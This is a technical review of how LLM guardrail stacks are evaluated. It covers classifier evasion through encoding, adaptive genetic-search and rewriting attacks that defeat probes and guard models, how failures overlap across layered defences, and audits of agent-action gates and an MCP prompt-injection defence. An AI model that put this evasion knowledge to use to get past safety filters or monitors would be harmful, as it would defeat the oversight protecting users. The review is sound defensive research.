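A guardrail classifier is usually separate from the model it protects and much smaller. The larger model can often interpret unusual spellings, encodings and less common languages that the classifier handles badly. When that happens, the model picks up the harmful meaning, but the classifier's score doesn't reflect it.

The Reflex-Guard tests measured the effect for one standard text encoding. Before classifying a prompt, the filter detects encoded passages and decodes them. With this step off, it caught 7 of 100 encoded harmful prompts, and their average score was 0.09. With the step on, the same classifier caught all 100, and the average score was 0.63.

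Decoding took less than a tenth of a millisecond, so it is an effective fix where it applies. However, the developer has to anticipate each transformation. The protected model may be able to interpret many that the developer missed, and a new version may interpret more.

A probe should suffer less from this mismatch, since it reads the protected model's own activations. How much less depends partly on where in the network it reads them. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, studied five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model a fixed role as a customer-service agent and sent it prompts designed to override that role. Whenever the model complied, they reran the prompt, replacing the activations at one layer with the average from runs in which the model had resisted, and checked whether it still complied.

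In the main 36-layer test model, the replacement made little difference before layer 19. At layer 24, it turned compliance into resistance about nine times in ten. Yet a probe could tell attacks from harmless prompts with at least 80% accuracy at every layer. The early layers evidently contain enough information to recognise an attack's wording, while the model's behaviour depends on activations in much later layers.

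Wen and colleagues found that detectors on early layers got worse when simple disguises changed the surface of the text. A detector at the late layer where the replacement had the most effect was more robust. This fits the idea that early layers mostly represent the text as written.

The evidence is stronger for some attacks than for others. On two public collections with more varied wording, replacing the activations changed the outcome only about 12% of the time, though the effect still appeared in the late layers. For instructions hidden in retrieved documents, random activations of the same size worked as well as the averaged ones. Disguised prompts are also an easier test for a detector than prompts that an attacker has adjusted using the detector's score.

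### An attacker who searches for low scores

All the tests described so far in this section used prompts that did not change in response to the classifier. An attacker who can find out which prompts pass will keep using those, so even a well-trained classifier with a sensible threshold can end up receiving only prompts that it misclassifies.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the block rates of five layers on the same 100 harmful behaviours in three forms: the plain request, the request with a ready-made string of characters appended, and a prompt that the genetic search optimised against the layer being tested. The stack's other two layers never block anything. The table gives the results with Vicuna-7B as the protected model.

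| Layer | Plain request | Ready-made string | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Middle-layer probe | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Early-layer probe | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Guard model (8 billion parameters) | 98% | 98% | 96% |

The likelihood filter has the most extreme results. Its recall is 100% on the ready-made string, which is gibberish, and 0% on the genetic search's prompts, which are built from fluent sentences. A vendor could truthfully report either figure, depending on which attack it tested.

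The token-anomaly statistic blocked no prompts from any of the three kinds of attack because its threshold, set so that 1% of ordinary instructions would exceed it, was too high. It did block some prompts in the study's later tests on Llama-2.

The middle-layer probe's threshold blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless requests. At that false-positive rate, the bell-curve example gives a recall of about 91%, and the probe came close, catching 89 of 100 plain harmful requests. The ready-made string cut that to 22, although nobody had designed it to evade the probe. The probe caught none of 300 genetic-search prompts over three runs.

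The probe missed all 300 attacked prompts because the search lowered their scores into the range where legitimate prompts score. They scored 66.4 points lower on average than the plain requests for the same behaviours, and the highest score among them was −10.5, below the probe's threshold of −5.2. In the bell-curve example, by contrast, an attack that moved the harmful mean halfway towards the legitimate one still left 9% of prompts above the threshold.

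Lowering the threshold is therefore a much weaker remedy than it was for Tev1-0.8B. It would flag more legitimate requests, and the attacker could repeat the search against the new threshold.

The middle-layer probe blocked far more attacked prompts, 48 of 100, when the protected model was Llama-2-7b-chat. Alotaibi and Ahmed do not count these blocks as a success for the probe. They attribute the difference to the attack, which fell much further short of its objective on Llama-2. The search failed to find a prompt that passed the probe within its budget for the 48 blocked behaviours, and found one for the other 52. When the same attack ran against Llama-2 with no guardrail, it succeeded on only one of the 48.

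An attacker's success depends partly on what they can observe. The search used the layer's own block decisions to choose among candidate prompts. A company that returns only a generic refusal reveals less, because the attacker can't tell whether it came from the guardrail or the model. The study didn't test how much this would have raised the layers' recall.

### A guard model that resisted one attack and not another

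The guard model is the exception to most of this. It blocked between 96% and 98% of prompts in all three columns, on both protected models. Under the genetic search, it reduced attack success on Vicuna from 74% to 3%, while no other layer got it below 65%. From these results alone, it would be reasonable to conclude that one good classifier is enough.

The rewriting attack can reword the harmful request itself, which the genetic search has to leave unchanged. It tried about a thirtieth as many candidates as the genetic search.

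| Layer around Vicuna | Attack success, genetic search | Attack success, rewriting attack |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 74% | 24% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The smaller budget can explain why the rewriting attack did worse in every row except the last, but not why it did better against the guard model. Of the 64 attempts in which at least one attack got a harmful answer past the guard model, 55 succeeded only with rewriting, 6 only with the genetic search and 3 with both.

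Alotaibi and Ahmed examined the prompts to find the reason. The genetic search surrounds the request with other sentences, and the guard model classifies the result as a jailbreak. The rewriting attack changes the request itself so that the guard model classifies it as harmless. On this account, the 96% recall depended on restricting the attacker to prompts that still contained the original harmful request. Young's results are consistent with this explanation, since Qwen3Guard did badly on a set in which many harmful requests had a professional framing.

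The rewriting attack succeeded in 67 of 300 attempts with no guardrail (the first row of the table) and in 58 of 300 with the guard model. Chance could easily produce a difference of nine, so the test doesn't establish that the guard model gave any protection against this attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed note in its favour that 81% of the rewriting attempts failed against it, but 78% failed without it.

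This comparison is somewhat unfair to the guard model, because the searches against guarded models could start from prompts already found in the search against the unguarded model. The rewriting attack also tried only 24 candidates per behaviour. With more candidates, it might have succeeded more often against the unguarded model and shown a clearer benefit from the guard model, but it might equally have got past the guard model more often.

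The refusal-priming prompt was the most effective layer against the rewriting attack, cutting its success rate from 22% to 7%, but it made no measurable difference against the genetic search. Both attacks were run against the same stack, model and behaviours. A team that kept only the best layer against the genetic search would have kept the guard model and dropped the refusal-priming prompt.

The published results don't include the guard model's recall against the rewriting attack, but the attack's success rate sets an upper limit on it. An attack can succeed only if the guard model lets it through, so the guard missed at least 19% of behaviours and its recall was at most 81%. Its recall may be much lower, because Vicuna also declined some of the requests that got past the guard.

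### What a recall figure has to be quoted with

Recall must be reported with the false-positive rate at the same threshold and a description of the legitimate traffic used to measure that rate. Without these, readers can't tell whether Tev1-0.8B's 9.6% recall reflects a bad classifier or a badly placed threshold. The area under the ROC curve can supplement the recall figure but can't replace it.

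A test result also needs a description of the attack. For a static test, the description should cover where the prompts came from and whether they were public before the developer trained the classifier. For an adaptive test, it should cover what the attacker knew, what the attacker could change and how many candidate prompts the attacker tried. Results from one attack family aren't enough to support a general claim about a classifier's strength.

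Results for probes also need to include which model was protected, because the same probe design blocked none of the optimised prompts on Vicuna and about half on Llama-2. Alotaibi and Ahmed go further and treat any measured defensive strength as a property of the guardrail stack, the adversary and the target together.

The percentage should also be reported with the number of prompts, since Young puts the margin of error on the 145 new prompts at about eight points. For example, the full result for the middle-layer probe is that it caught 0 of 300 prompts at a threshold set to flag 1% of 805 ordinary instructions, against a genetic search that checked a median of 720 candidates per behaviour, with Vicuna-7B as the protected model.

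## How the misses of separate layers combine

Defence in depth assumes that layers miss different attacks. Measuring each layer's recall separately can't test this, because a stack's miss rate also depends on how much the layers' misses overlap.

### The joint miss rate of two layers

The two layers have miss rates m₁ and m₂, and J is the share of attacks that both layers miss. A veto stack misses an attack only if both layers do, so J is the stack's miss rate.

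To find J, give each layer a score of 1 for every attack it misses and 0 for every attack it catches. The scores average m₁ and m₂. Their product is 1 only when both layers miss, so it averages J, and the covariance of the scores is J − m₁m₂. A score that is 1 in a share m of cases and 0 in the rest has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the failure correlation, φ (phi). Rearranging gives:

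J = m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The formula is exact only if both layers examine the same prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that it does not apply when one layer changes the text the next one receives.

For two layers that miss 10% and 20% of attacks, the square root is 12%, so J, the share of attacks that both layers miss, is 2% plus 12% times the correlation φ. The stack misses 2% of attacks if the layers' misses are uncorrelated and 5.6% if the correlation is 0.3.

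In the best case, the layers never miss the same attack, so J is zero and φ is about −0.17 in this example. If the two miss rates total more than 100%, some overlap is unavoidable, and J is at least m₁ + m₂ − 1. In the worst case, the weaker layer misses everything that the stronger one misses, so J is 10% and the weaker layer adds no protection.

In that worst case φ is only 0.67, because layers with different miss rates can't miss exactly the same set of attacks. If m₁ is the smaller miss rate, the largest possible φ is √(m₁(1 − m₂) / (m₂(1 − m₁))). A φ of 0.6 can therefore mean almost complete overlap for one pair of layers and much less overlap for another.

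The same correlation does more damage to a pair of good layers than to a pair of poor ones.

| Miss rate of each layer | Joint miss rate, φ = 0 | Joint miss rate, φ = 0.3 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 8.8% | 2.2 times |
| 10% | 1% | 3.7% | 3.7 times |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.31% | 31 times |

Even so, the second layer helps in every row. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that positive correlation shrinks the benefit of adding a layer but doesn't remove it, as long as the new layer catches something the first one misses.

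### Gated cascades

In a gated cascade that blocks a prompt only if both layers flag it, an attack gets through if either layer misses it. The cascade's miss rate is therefore m₁ + m₂ − J, where m₁ and m₂ are the layers' own miss rates and J is the share of attacks that both miss. This rate is never lower than the first layer's own miss rate.

A cascade's miss rate is the sum of the two layers' miss rates minus J, the share of attacks that both miss, so correlated misses help. With layers that miss 10% and 20% of attacks, the cascade misses 28% if the misses are unrelated and 20% if they overlap as much as possible. The ideal gate misses only attacks that the second layer would have missed anyway. Picking two very different detectors is therefore right for a veto stack but may be wrong for a cascade.

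Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, tested a cascade of this kind. The main model already assigns a probability to every possible next token as it processes a prompt, and the gate uses these probabilities to measure how uncertain the predictions are. It keeps a running total, which never drops below zero, of how far the uncertainty in the user's text rises above a baseline taken from the developer's fixed instructions. The effect of a brief spike soon fades, but a sustained rise pushes the total over the threshold. Sustained rises are typical of attacks in which an optimiser has added text to the end of a harmful request.

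Prompts above the threshold went to Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta. The test used 17,297 prompts, of which 724 were attacks.

| Guard model | Recall alone | Recall behind the gate | Guard calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 85% | 82% | 42.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 67% | 65% | 33.8% |

The gate lowered recall by two or three points but cut the guard's computation by a third or more, which seems worthwhile. The loss was small because the gate was lenient. With Llama Guard 1, it forwarded 9,996 prompts, including at least 56% of all the legitimate ones. Anthropic's cascade escalates only about 5.5% of traffic, so its first layer has to be far more selective. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose their thresholds using the results on these same prompts, so a live system would probably do slightly worse.

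The bigger doubt is about other kinds of attack, because all 724 attacks had the added text that the gate is designed to detect. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe that ordinary harmful requests, without this text, produce about as much uncertainty as the developer's instructions. The gate would presumably keep many of these requests from reaching the guard, even though a guard model can be very good at catching them, as the one in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack was.

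### Why separately built layers miss the same attacks

Two layers can have correlated misses even if they share no code, training data or developer, because some attacks are harder than others for both layers to catch.

Suppose two layers both catch every attack in the easier half, and each independently misses 20% of the harder half. Each layer then misses 10% of all attacks, so multiplying the two rates predicts that both layers will miss 1%. But they both miss 4% of the harder half (20% of 20%), which is 2% of all attacks. This is twice the predicted rate, even though only the difficulty of the attacks links the layers' misses.

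The excess grows as the difficulty becomes more concentrated. Each layer in the following table misses 10% of attacks overall.

| Share of attacks that are hard | Each layer's miss rate on those | Joint miss rate | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 1% | 0 |
| Half | 20% | 2% | 0.11 |
| A fifth | 50% | 5% | 0.44 |
| A tenth | 100% | 10% | 1 |

If each attack is as likely to evade one layer as the other, the joint miss rate is m² plus the variance of the miss probability across attacks, where m is each layer's average miss rate. Variance is never negative, so shared difficulty can only raise the joint miss rate above the m² predicted by multiplying the layers' miss rates.

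This idea comes from research on software reliability. Engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions together and taking a majority vote. The expected gain in reliability depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

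Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two inputs.

One pair of versions shows the formula's worst case. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on all of those and 613 others. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have shared no failures. φ for this pair is only about 0.59, but that is the highest value their failure rates allow.

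Several programmers made the same subtle mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are simply harder and lead different people into the same errors. They also suggest that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. They caution that the result comes from one small application and doesn't mean using several versions is useless.

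Eckhardt and Lee gave the mathematical account in 1985. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that failures in their model cannot be independent when difficulty varies between inputs, and that the size of the effect depends on a variance that is hard to estimate in practice.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to versions developed by different methods. Different methods may have trouble with different inputs, so the extended model replaces the variance in difficulty with the covariance between the two methods' difficulties, which can be negative. If one layer misses 20% of one half of the attacks and none of the other half, and a second layer does the reverse, each layer misses 10% overall but no attack gets past both.

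Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that engineers can't reasonably assume different software versions fail independently, so they have to assess the actual dependence, which is hard. They find clear evidence that diverse versions improve reliability but no agreement on how much. They also describe a more thorough kind of diversity, in which subsystems differ in their inputs and operating principles. For example, an aircraft might measure its altitude with instruments based on different physics. The nearest equivalent in a guardrail stack is to combine a language model with a layer that doesn't use one.

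### Rules and judge models on the same dangerous actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested such a combination on AI agents. Before an agent runs a command or changes a database, a gate can examine the proposed action and stop it. The test used 1,119 proposed actions with known correct verdicts. A gate should block 560 of them, allow 379 and give a warning for 180. Yang measured misses on the 560 that should be blocked.

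The stack had one rule layer and four judge models. The rule layer compared the text of each action with 174 fixed patterns, without using a language model. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. They saw the action but not the human-written description that came with it, because 126 of the 560 descriptions contained a word that gave away the answer. All the layers judged the same actions, as the joint-miss formula requires. Unlike the attacks for which Alotaibi and Ahmed measured correlations, these actions were not adapted to the layers.

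The main comparison is between a pair of judges and a pair made up of the rule layer and a judge.

| | Haiku and Opus | Rule layer and Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rates alone | 10.5% and 10.5% | 13.4% and 10.5% |
| Joint miss rate if independent | 1.1% (about 6 actions) | 1.4% (about 8 actions) |
| Observed joint miss rate | 5.2% (29 actions) | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| φ | 0.43 | −0.02 |

Almost five times as many dangerous actions got past both judges as would be expected if their misses were independent. One judge missed half of the actions that the other missed. The number that got past both the rule layer and the judge was very close to what would be expected from independent misses, even though the rule layer is the least accurate of the three.

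The correlation was statistically significant for all six pairs of judges and for none of the four pairs that included the rule layer. Using judges from different companies did little to reduce the overlap. Yang added a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, and its misses overlapped with those of the other judges about as much as the Claude models' misses overlapped with each other.

Shared difficulty could explain much of this overlap. In the earlier example, an overlap of this size appears when each layer misses half of the hardest fifth of attacks. Yang scored the difficulty of each action by how many of the other layers missed it. This score could account for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess overlap, depending on which layers it included and how Yang defined a miss. The data can't show whether the rest comes from a weakness that language models share. Yang checked one possible shared weakness,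 commands disguised by encoding or indirect wording. Pairs of judges tended to miss those together less often than other dangerous actions, though the counts were small.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang summarises each stack with a number called multiplication-equivalent layers. It answers a hypothetical question: how many independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, would produce the observed joint miss rate? The typical rate, g, is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. Since n independent layers would jointly miss gⁿ, the measure is:

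n = ln J / ln g

For Haiku and Opus, g is 10.5% and J is 5.2%. The logarithms are −2.25 and −2.96, so n is about 1.3, and the two judges are equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers. For the rule layer and Opus, g is √(13.4% × 10.5%), or 11.9%, and J is 1.25%. The logarithms are −2.13 and −4.38, so n is about 2.1, and the pair is equivalent to about two independent layers. Here n slightly exceeds 2 only because the pair missed seven actions together, when independence predicts eight.

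The measure is lowest when the less accurate layer misses every attack that the more accurate layer misses. J then equals the smaller miss rate, so the minimum is the natural logarithm of that rate divided by ln g. This minimum is exactly 1 for two layers with equal miss rates and 1.06 for the rule layer and Opus.

The floor matters most for very unequal layers. Yang also tested a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns that missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions. When this list was paired with a judge, the floor was between 1.83 and 1.88, so the pair would score almost 2 even if the list caught nothing that the judge missed. A score near 2 is evidence of independence only when the floor is well below 2.

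Adding more judges improves protection slowly. Under the stricter of Yang's two definitions of a miss, three Claude judges together protected as well as 1.46 independent layers with the same typical miss rate, and adding GPT-5.5 raised the figure to 1.65.

### Two definitions of a miss

A layer in Yang's test could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a human for review. A review counts as a catch under the primary definition but as a miss under the strict one, because the layer hasn't stopped the action. The rates of 10.5% and 13.4% use the primary definition.

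The choice of definition has a large effect on GPT-5.5, which asked for review on 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate rises from 1.4% under the primary definition to 9.8% under the strict one, which takes it from by far the most accurate judge to an ordinary one. Under the primary definition, 26 actions got past all three Claude judges. GPT-5.5 counts as catching 21 of them, but for 8 of those 21 it only asked for review.

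Five of Yang's conclusions changed with the definition of a catch, each shifting in favour of GPT-5.5 when reviews counted as catches. Under both definitions, judge pairs were equivalent to fewer layers than rule-layer pairs. Judge pairs were equivalent to 1.22 to 1.44 layers under the strict definition and 1.21 to 1.57 under the primary one, while rule-layer pairs were equivalent to 1.86 to 2.09 and 1.80 to 2.13 respectively.

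The definition that suits a company depends on whether it has people to do the reviews and how often they decide correctly. Yang had no data on human reviewers.

### How firm the independence is

Seven joint misses are too few to prove independence. The 95% interval for the rule layer and Opus runs from 1.72 to 2.48 equivalent layers. Yang also set a formal test in advance, which required the odds of one layer missing to change by less than a factor of two when the other layer missed. None of the four pairs that included the rule layer passed after correction for multiple tests. Yang says that the test detected no correlation, not that it established independence.

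Combining different kinds of actions may also have hidden some correlation. The 560 actions come from three collections, and the rule layer and the judge did poorly on different ones. On 87 actions that mostly involve cloud services and infrastructure, the rule layer missed 46, but Yang's figures imply that Opus missed one. On the largest collection, with 344 dangerous actions, both missed the same six, about twice as many as expected if their misses were independent. These two effects cancel when the collections are combined. When Yang compared actions only within the same collection, all four rule-layer pairs had a positive association, though none was statistically significant.

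A stack benefits when its layers are weak on different kinds of material, but how much it benefits depends on the mix of traffic. A company whose agents do mostly one kind of work may benefit less than the combined figures suggest.

When Yang changed the judges, the difference between the two types of pair was much more stable than the miss rates. In a repeat with fixed model versions, judge pairs were equivalent to 1.20 to 1.37 layers and rule-layer pairs to 1.88 to 2.18 under the strict definition. Claude Sonnet 5 had missed 95 dangerous actions under the primary definition, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in the repeat.

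### Unfamiliar actions

The rule layer's miss rate was 52.9% (46 of 87) on the cloud collection, compared with about 6% on the other two. The lower rates make the layer look better than it is, because Yang, who both developed and tested it, tuned it on one of those collections and added rules when actions in the other exposed a gap. Yang didn't adjust the rules to fit the cloud collection.

Even if two layers miss attacks independently, one that misses 52.9% of attacks lets through about half of those the other misses. A layer's contribution to the stack depends on its own recall as well as its independence from the other layer.

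All three collections come from Yang's own project and contain actions written as test cases, so Yang repeated the test on 558 risky commands from another team's benchmark. Every layer missed most of them: the rule layer missed 431, and the three judges missed between 336 and 407. On a scale from 0 (the floor) to 1 (full independence), rule-layer pairs scored 0.43 to 0.49 and judge pairs 0.11 to 0.19. Pairing a judge with the rule layer was still better than pairing it with another judge, but such pairs were only about halfway to independence. Most of the overlap arose because the same commands were hard for all the layers, so the figure of about two equivalent layers should not be expected to hold on such commands.

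An attacker could do more damage than unfamiliar material does because, as Yang acknowledges, someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

### Accuracy alone and what a layer adds

One way to address the rule layer's poor result on cloud actions is to add more rules. Yang tested a pack of additional cloud rules, which its developers had written without using this collection. By the usual measure, the pack worked. Under the primary definition, the rule layer's misses on the cloud collection fell from 46 to 29, and its miss rate over all 560 actions fell from 13.4% to 10.0%. Under the strict definition, the miss rate over all actions fell from 13.9% to 11.1%.

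Adding the pack would not change which dangerous actions the stack lets through. For each possible set of three judges, Yang listed the dangerous actions that all three let through and counted how many of those the rule layer caught. The counts were the same with and without the pack, because each of the four judges had already caught every cloud action that the pack newly blocked.

The pack even lowered the number of multiplication-equivalent layers for the rule layer and Haiku on the cloud collection, from 2.03 to 1.81. The pair still jointly missed two actions, but the two layers' typical miss rate had fallen, so the same joint miss rate now counted as less independent. The measure is useful for finding layers that fail on different inputs, but judging whether a change made the stack safer requires the joint miss rate.

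Under the strict definition, 32 dangerous actions got past all three Claude judges. The original rule layer caught 28 of them, while GPT-5.5, used as a fourth judge, caught 13. The rule layer was the better addition even though it had a higher miss rate than GPT-5.5 (13.9% compared with 9.8%).

But low accuracy is not an advantage in itself. The crude list of 50 patterns caught only 2 of the 32. Yang recommends choosing candidate layers that work in different ways, then measuring the assembled stack.

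## What a full stack gains over one detector, and what it costs

A stack can catch more attacks than a single detector simply because it flags more inputs overall, including harmless ones. A fair comparison therefore tests both on the same attacks, at the same false-positive rate, and with the same definition of a catch. The detector tested alone must also be the one that runs inside the stack.

Published results often lack the figures needed to compare a full stack with a single detector. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) examined six defences for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to external tools. A usable false-positive rate was available for only three of them.

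### Why the false-positive rates have to match

The detector from the earlier bell-curve example, whose scores average 0 on legitimate requests and 2 on attacks, catches 37% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. A veto stack of two such detectors also has to keep its overall false-positive rate at 1%, so if their false alarms are independent, each detector can flag only about 0.5% of legitimate requests. At that stricter threshold, each catches 28% of attacks.

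If the two detectors' misses are uncorrelated, the pair catches 48.5% of attacks, clearly more than one detector alone. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the pair catches only 28%, which is less than one detector alone. By the joint-miss formula, the pair does worse than one detector once the failure correlation exceeds about 0.56.

When detectors wrongly flag the same legitimate requests, each can use a looser threshold without taking the stack over its false-alarm limit. The ideal second layer would flag the same legitimate requests as the first but miss different attacks.

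### The CASCADE audit

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also audited their own defence, CASCADE, which screens text before it reaches an MCP application. A rule module looks for known patterns, and a semantic stage compares the text's meaning with 565 reference texts. A policy stage then combines the results into a verdict, which is to allow the text, block it or refer it to a person. In one configuration, a local copy of Meta's Llama 3 also examines some doubtful cases.

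The test used 5,000 texts: 3,479 attacks and 1,521 harmless texts. A rule engine with 93 patterns, running alone, flagged 2,124 attacks and 92 harmless texts, for a recall of 61.05% and a false-positive rate of 6.05%. The pipeline without Llama 3 flagged 3,297 attacks and 178 harmless texts, for a recall of 94.77% and a false-positive rate of 11.70%.

The pipeline's policy stage can overrule the rule engine, so a rule match does not always block an attack. The full pipeline caught 1,223 attacks that the rule engine had missed, but it let through 50 that the rule engine had caught.

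The gain of 34 percentage points, which came with nearly twice as many false alarms, is from a comparison that meets only one of the four conditions. The two systems were tested on the same attacks but differed in everything else. The first version of the paper also presented the rule engine's results as those of the complete system, an error that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş have since corrected.

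### Referrals and denials

The 94.77% figure includes every text that the pipeline did not allow, even those it referred to a person. But the rule engine blocks every text it flags. Counting only denials gives very different results.

| | Rule engine alone | Pipeline | Pipeline with Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, counting referrals and denials | 61.05% | 94.77% | 94.77% |
| False-positive rate, counting referrals and denials | 6.05% | 11.70% | 11.70% |
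| Recall, counting denials only | 61.05% | 0.80% | 42.28% |
| False-positive rate, counting denials only | 6.05% | 1.51% | 4.73% |
| Share of all texts sent to human review | 0% | 68.5% | 38.6% |

The pipeline without Llama 3 blocked only 51 of the 5,000 texts and sent 3,424 to a person. As Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş acknowledge, it is a system for referring texts to reviewers, so its protection depends almost entirely on those reviewers. The same choice of definition reversed five conclusions in Yang's tests of agent actions.

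The audit didn't measure how many attacks reviewers would stop. The pipeline blocked 0.8% of attacks and referred 94% to reviewers, who would have to stop at least 64% of those they received to match the rule engine's recall of 61.05%. Adding Llama 3 would lower that requirement to 36%, because the pipeline would block more attacks automatically. If reviewers stopped 90%, the pipeline without Llama 3 would have a recall of about 85%.

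Even the few denials are weak evidence that the stack detected attacks. Twenty-four of the 51 occurred within the first 48 requests, while the component that supplies the blocking threshold was still warming up, and the same texts sometimes got a different verdict later in the run. The other 27 came from an output guard, which looks for leaked credentials in replies. The test had no replies, so the pipeline ran the guard on the first 100 characters of each input.

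Of those 27 denials, 23 were of harmless texts, including a question about resetting a forgotten password. These 23 account for the entire 1.51% false-positive rate, so that rate does not measure how well CASCADE detects attacks.

Llama 3 increased the number of denials but did not change the number of texts flagged. It processed 1,628 texts and turned 1,492 referrals into denials, 49 of them for harmless texts. A condition in the policy stage blocked all 93 of its suggestions to allow a text.

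In 90 of the 93 cases, Llama 3 had classified the text as not malicious, 57 times correctly. Accepting those 90 classifications would have lowered the false-positive rate from 11.70% to 8.0% and recall from 94.77% to 93.8%. The reduction in false positives seems worth the loss of recall, and it would have brought the pipeline's false-positive rate much closer to the rule engine's.

A definition of "caught" also has to separate a guardrail's blocks from the protected model's refusals. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured what share of a protected system's refusals came from its guardrail. That share was 0%, 41–45% or 99% in three settings that a results table would describe identically. It was 99% only when the testers showed the guardrail the plain request behind each disguised attack, which a guardrail in real use would never receive. Zhang and colleagues found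 that several publicly released test programs are structured so that testers can easily make this mistake without noticing.

### What flagging at random would achieve

Setting both CASCADE systems to the same false-positive rate would require rerunning them with new thresholds. A simpler check is to calculate how much recall the rule engine would gain if it flagged extra texts at random until its false-positive rate reached the pipeline's 11.70%.

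The rule engine passes 93.95% of harmless texts and 38.95% of attacks. Flagging a random 6.0% of the texts it passes would add 5.65 points to its false-positive rate (5.65 ÷ 93.95 = 6.0%) and 2.3 points to its recall. Recall would rise from 61.05% to only about 63.4%, compared with the pipeline's 94.77%.

This rules out indiscriminate flagging as the only reason the pipeline caught more attacks, but it doesn't show that several layers were necessary. The rule engine gives each text a risk score from 0 to 100 and flags those that score above 50, along with some others. Lowering that cut-off would probably catch more attacks than random flagging, and a single better detector might match the whole pipeline. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested neither option, nor any detector from another developer.

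The baseline also depends on counting referrals as catches. If only denials count, the pipeline did worse than chance. It caught 0.80% of attacks, while blocking 1.51% of texts at random would catch about 1.51%.

A comparison with random flags also can't show whether something in the test set made the attacks unusually easy for the pipeline to catch. This is more of a concern because CASCADE chose its thresholds using texts from the same collection.

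### A different rule module

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş compared the two systems' records for each text and found that the standalone rule engine differed from the rule module inside the pipeline. The standalone engine flagged 2,216 of the 5,000 texts, and the pipeline's module flagged 3,707. The module's recall was 83.53%, but its false-positive rate was 52.66%.

Going from the rule engine to the pipeline replaced one component and added others, so the 34-point gain can't be credited to the added layers. A better comparison uses the module's own results as the baseline.

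| | Attacks flagged (of 3,479) | Harmless texts flagged (of 1,521) |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline's rule module | 2,906 | 801 |
| Flags removed by later stages | −77 | −750 |
| Flags added by later stages | +468 | +127 |
| Whole pipeline | 3,297 | 178 |

On these figures, the later stages improved both measures, mostly by clearing false alarms. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş conclude that these stages mainly filter the output of a rule module that flags too much. In CASCADE's original description, by contrast, the rules are precise and the semantic stage finds the attacks they miss.

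The same guardrail can behave differently depending on where it runs. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tested guardrails for AI systems that act in physical environments, ran Llama Guard at two points. Its false-positive rate was 2.68% at the perception stage, before the agent had made a plan, and 18.39% when it checked the plan itself. The paper suggests this is because a detailed plan contains action verbs that look riskier out of context.

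### Wrapped texts

The view that the later stages act as a filter depends on how CASCADE's test set was built. Of the 5,000 texts, 65.6% consist of a body placed inside one of five fixed wrappers that imitate an exchange with a tool. The body is nearly always another text from the same set. Four of the wrappers contain suspicious wording of their own and appear only around attacks, while the fifth is neutral and appears only around harmless texts.

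The wrapper alone is therefore enough to tell whether a wrapped text is an attack. A rule that checks only whether a text starts with one of the four attack wrappers has a recall of 72.84% and no false positives, beating the 93-pattern rule engine on both measures.

Most texts appear both with and without a wrapper, so the audit could measure the wrapper's effect directly. The pipeline flagged 86.00% of attacks without a wrapper and 97.99% of the same attacks with one. For harmless texts, the wrapper cut the flagged share from 21.15% to 3.21%.

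The wrappers also account for most of the false alarms that the later stages removed. The rule module flagged all 747 wrapped harmless texts, but after the later stages only 24 were still flagged. Among the 774 unwrapped harmless texts, the later stages increased the number flagged from 54 to 154.

On the unwrapped texts, the later stages did roughly what the original description claimed. They found many attacks that the rules missed, but they also raised many false alarms. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read eight of the false alarms the pipeline had added, and four were everyday questions, including one about repairing a cracked pipe.

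The most informative results come from the 1,255 texts that remain after removing wrapped texts and duplicates.

| | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule engine alone | 43.48% | 6.01% |
| Rule engine plus random flags | about 53% | 21.13% |
| Pipeline, counting referrals | 85.84% | 21.13% |

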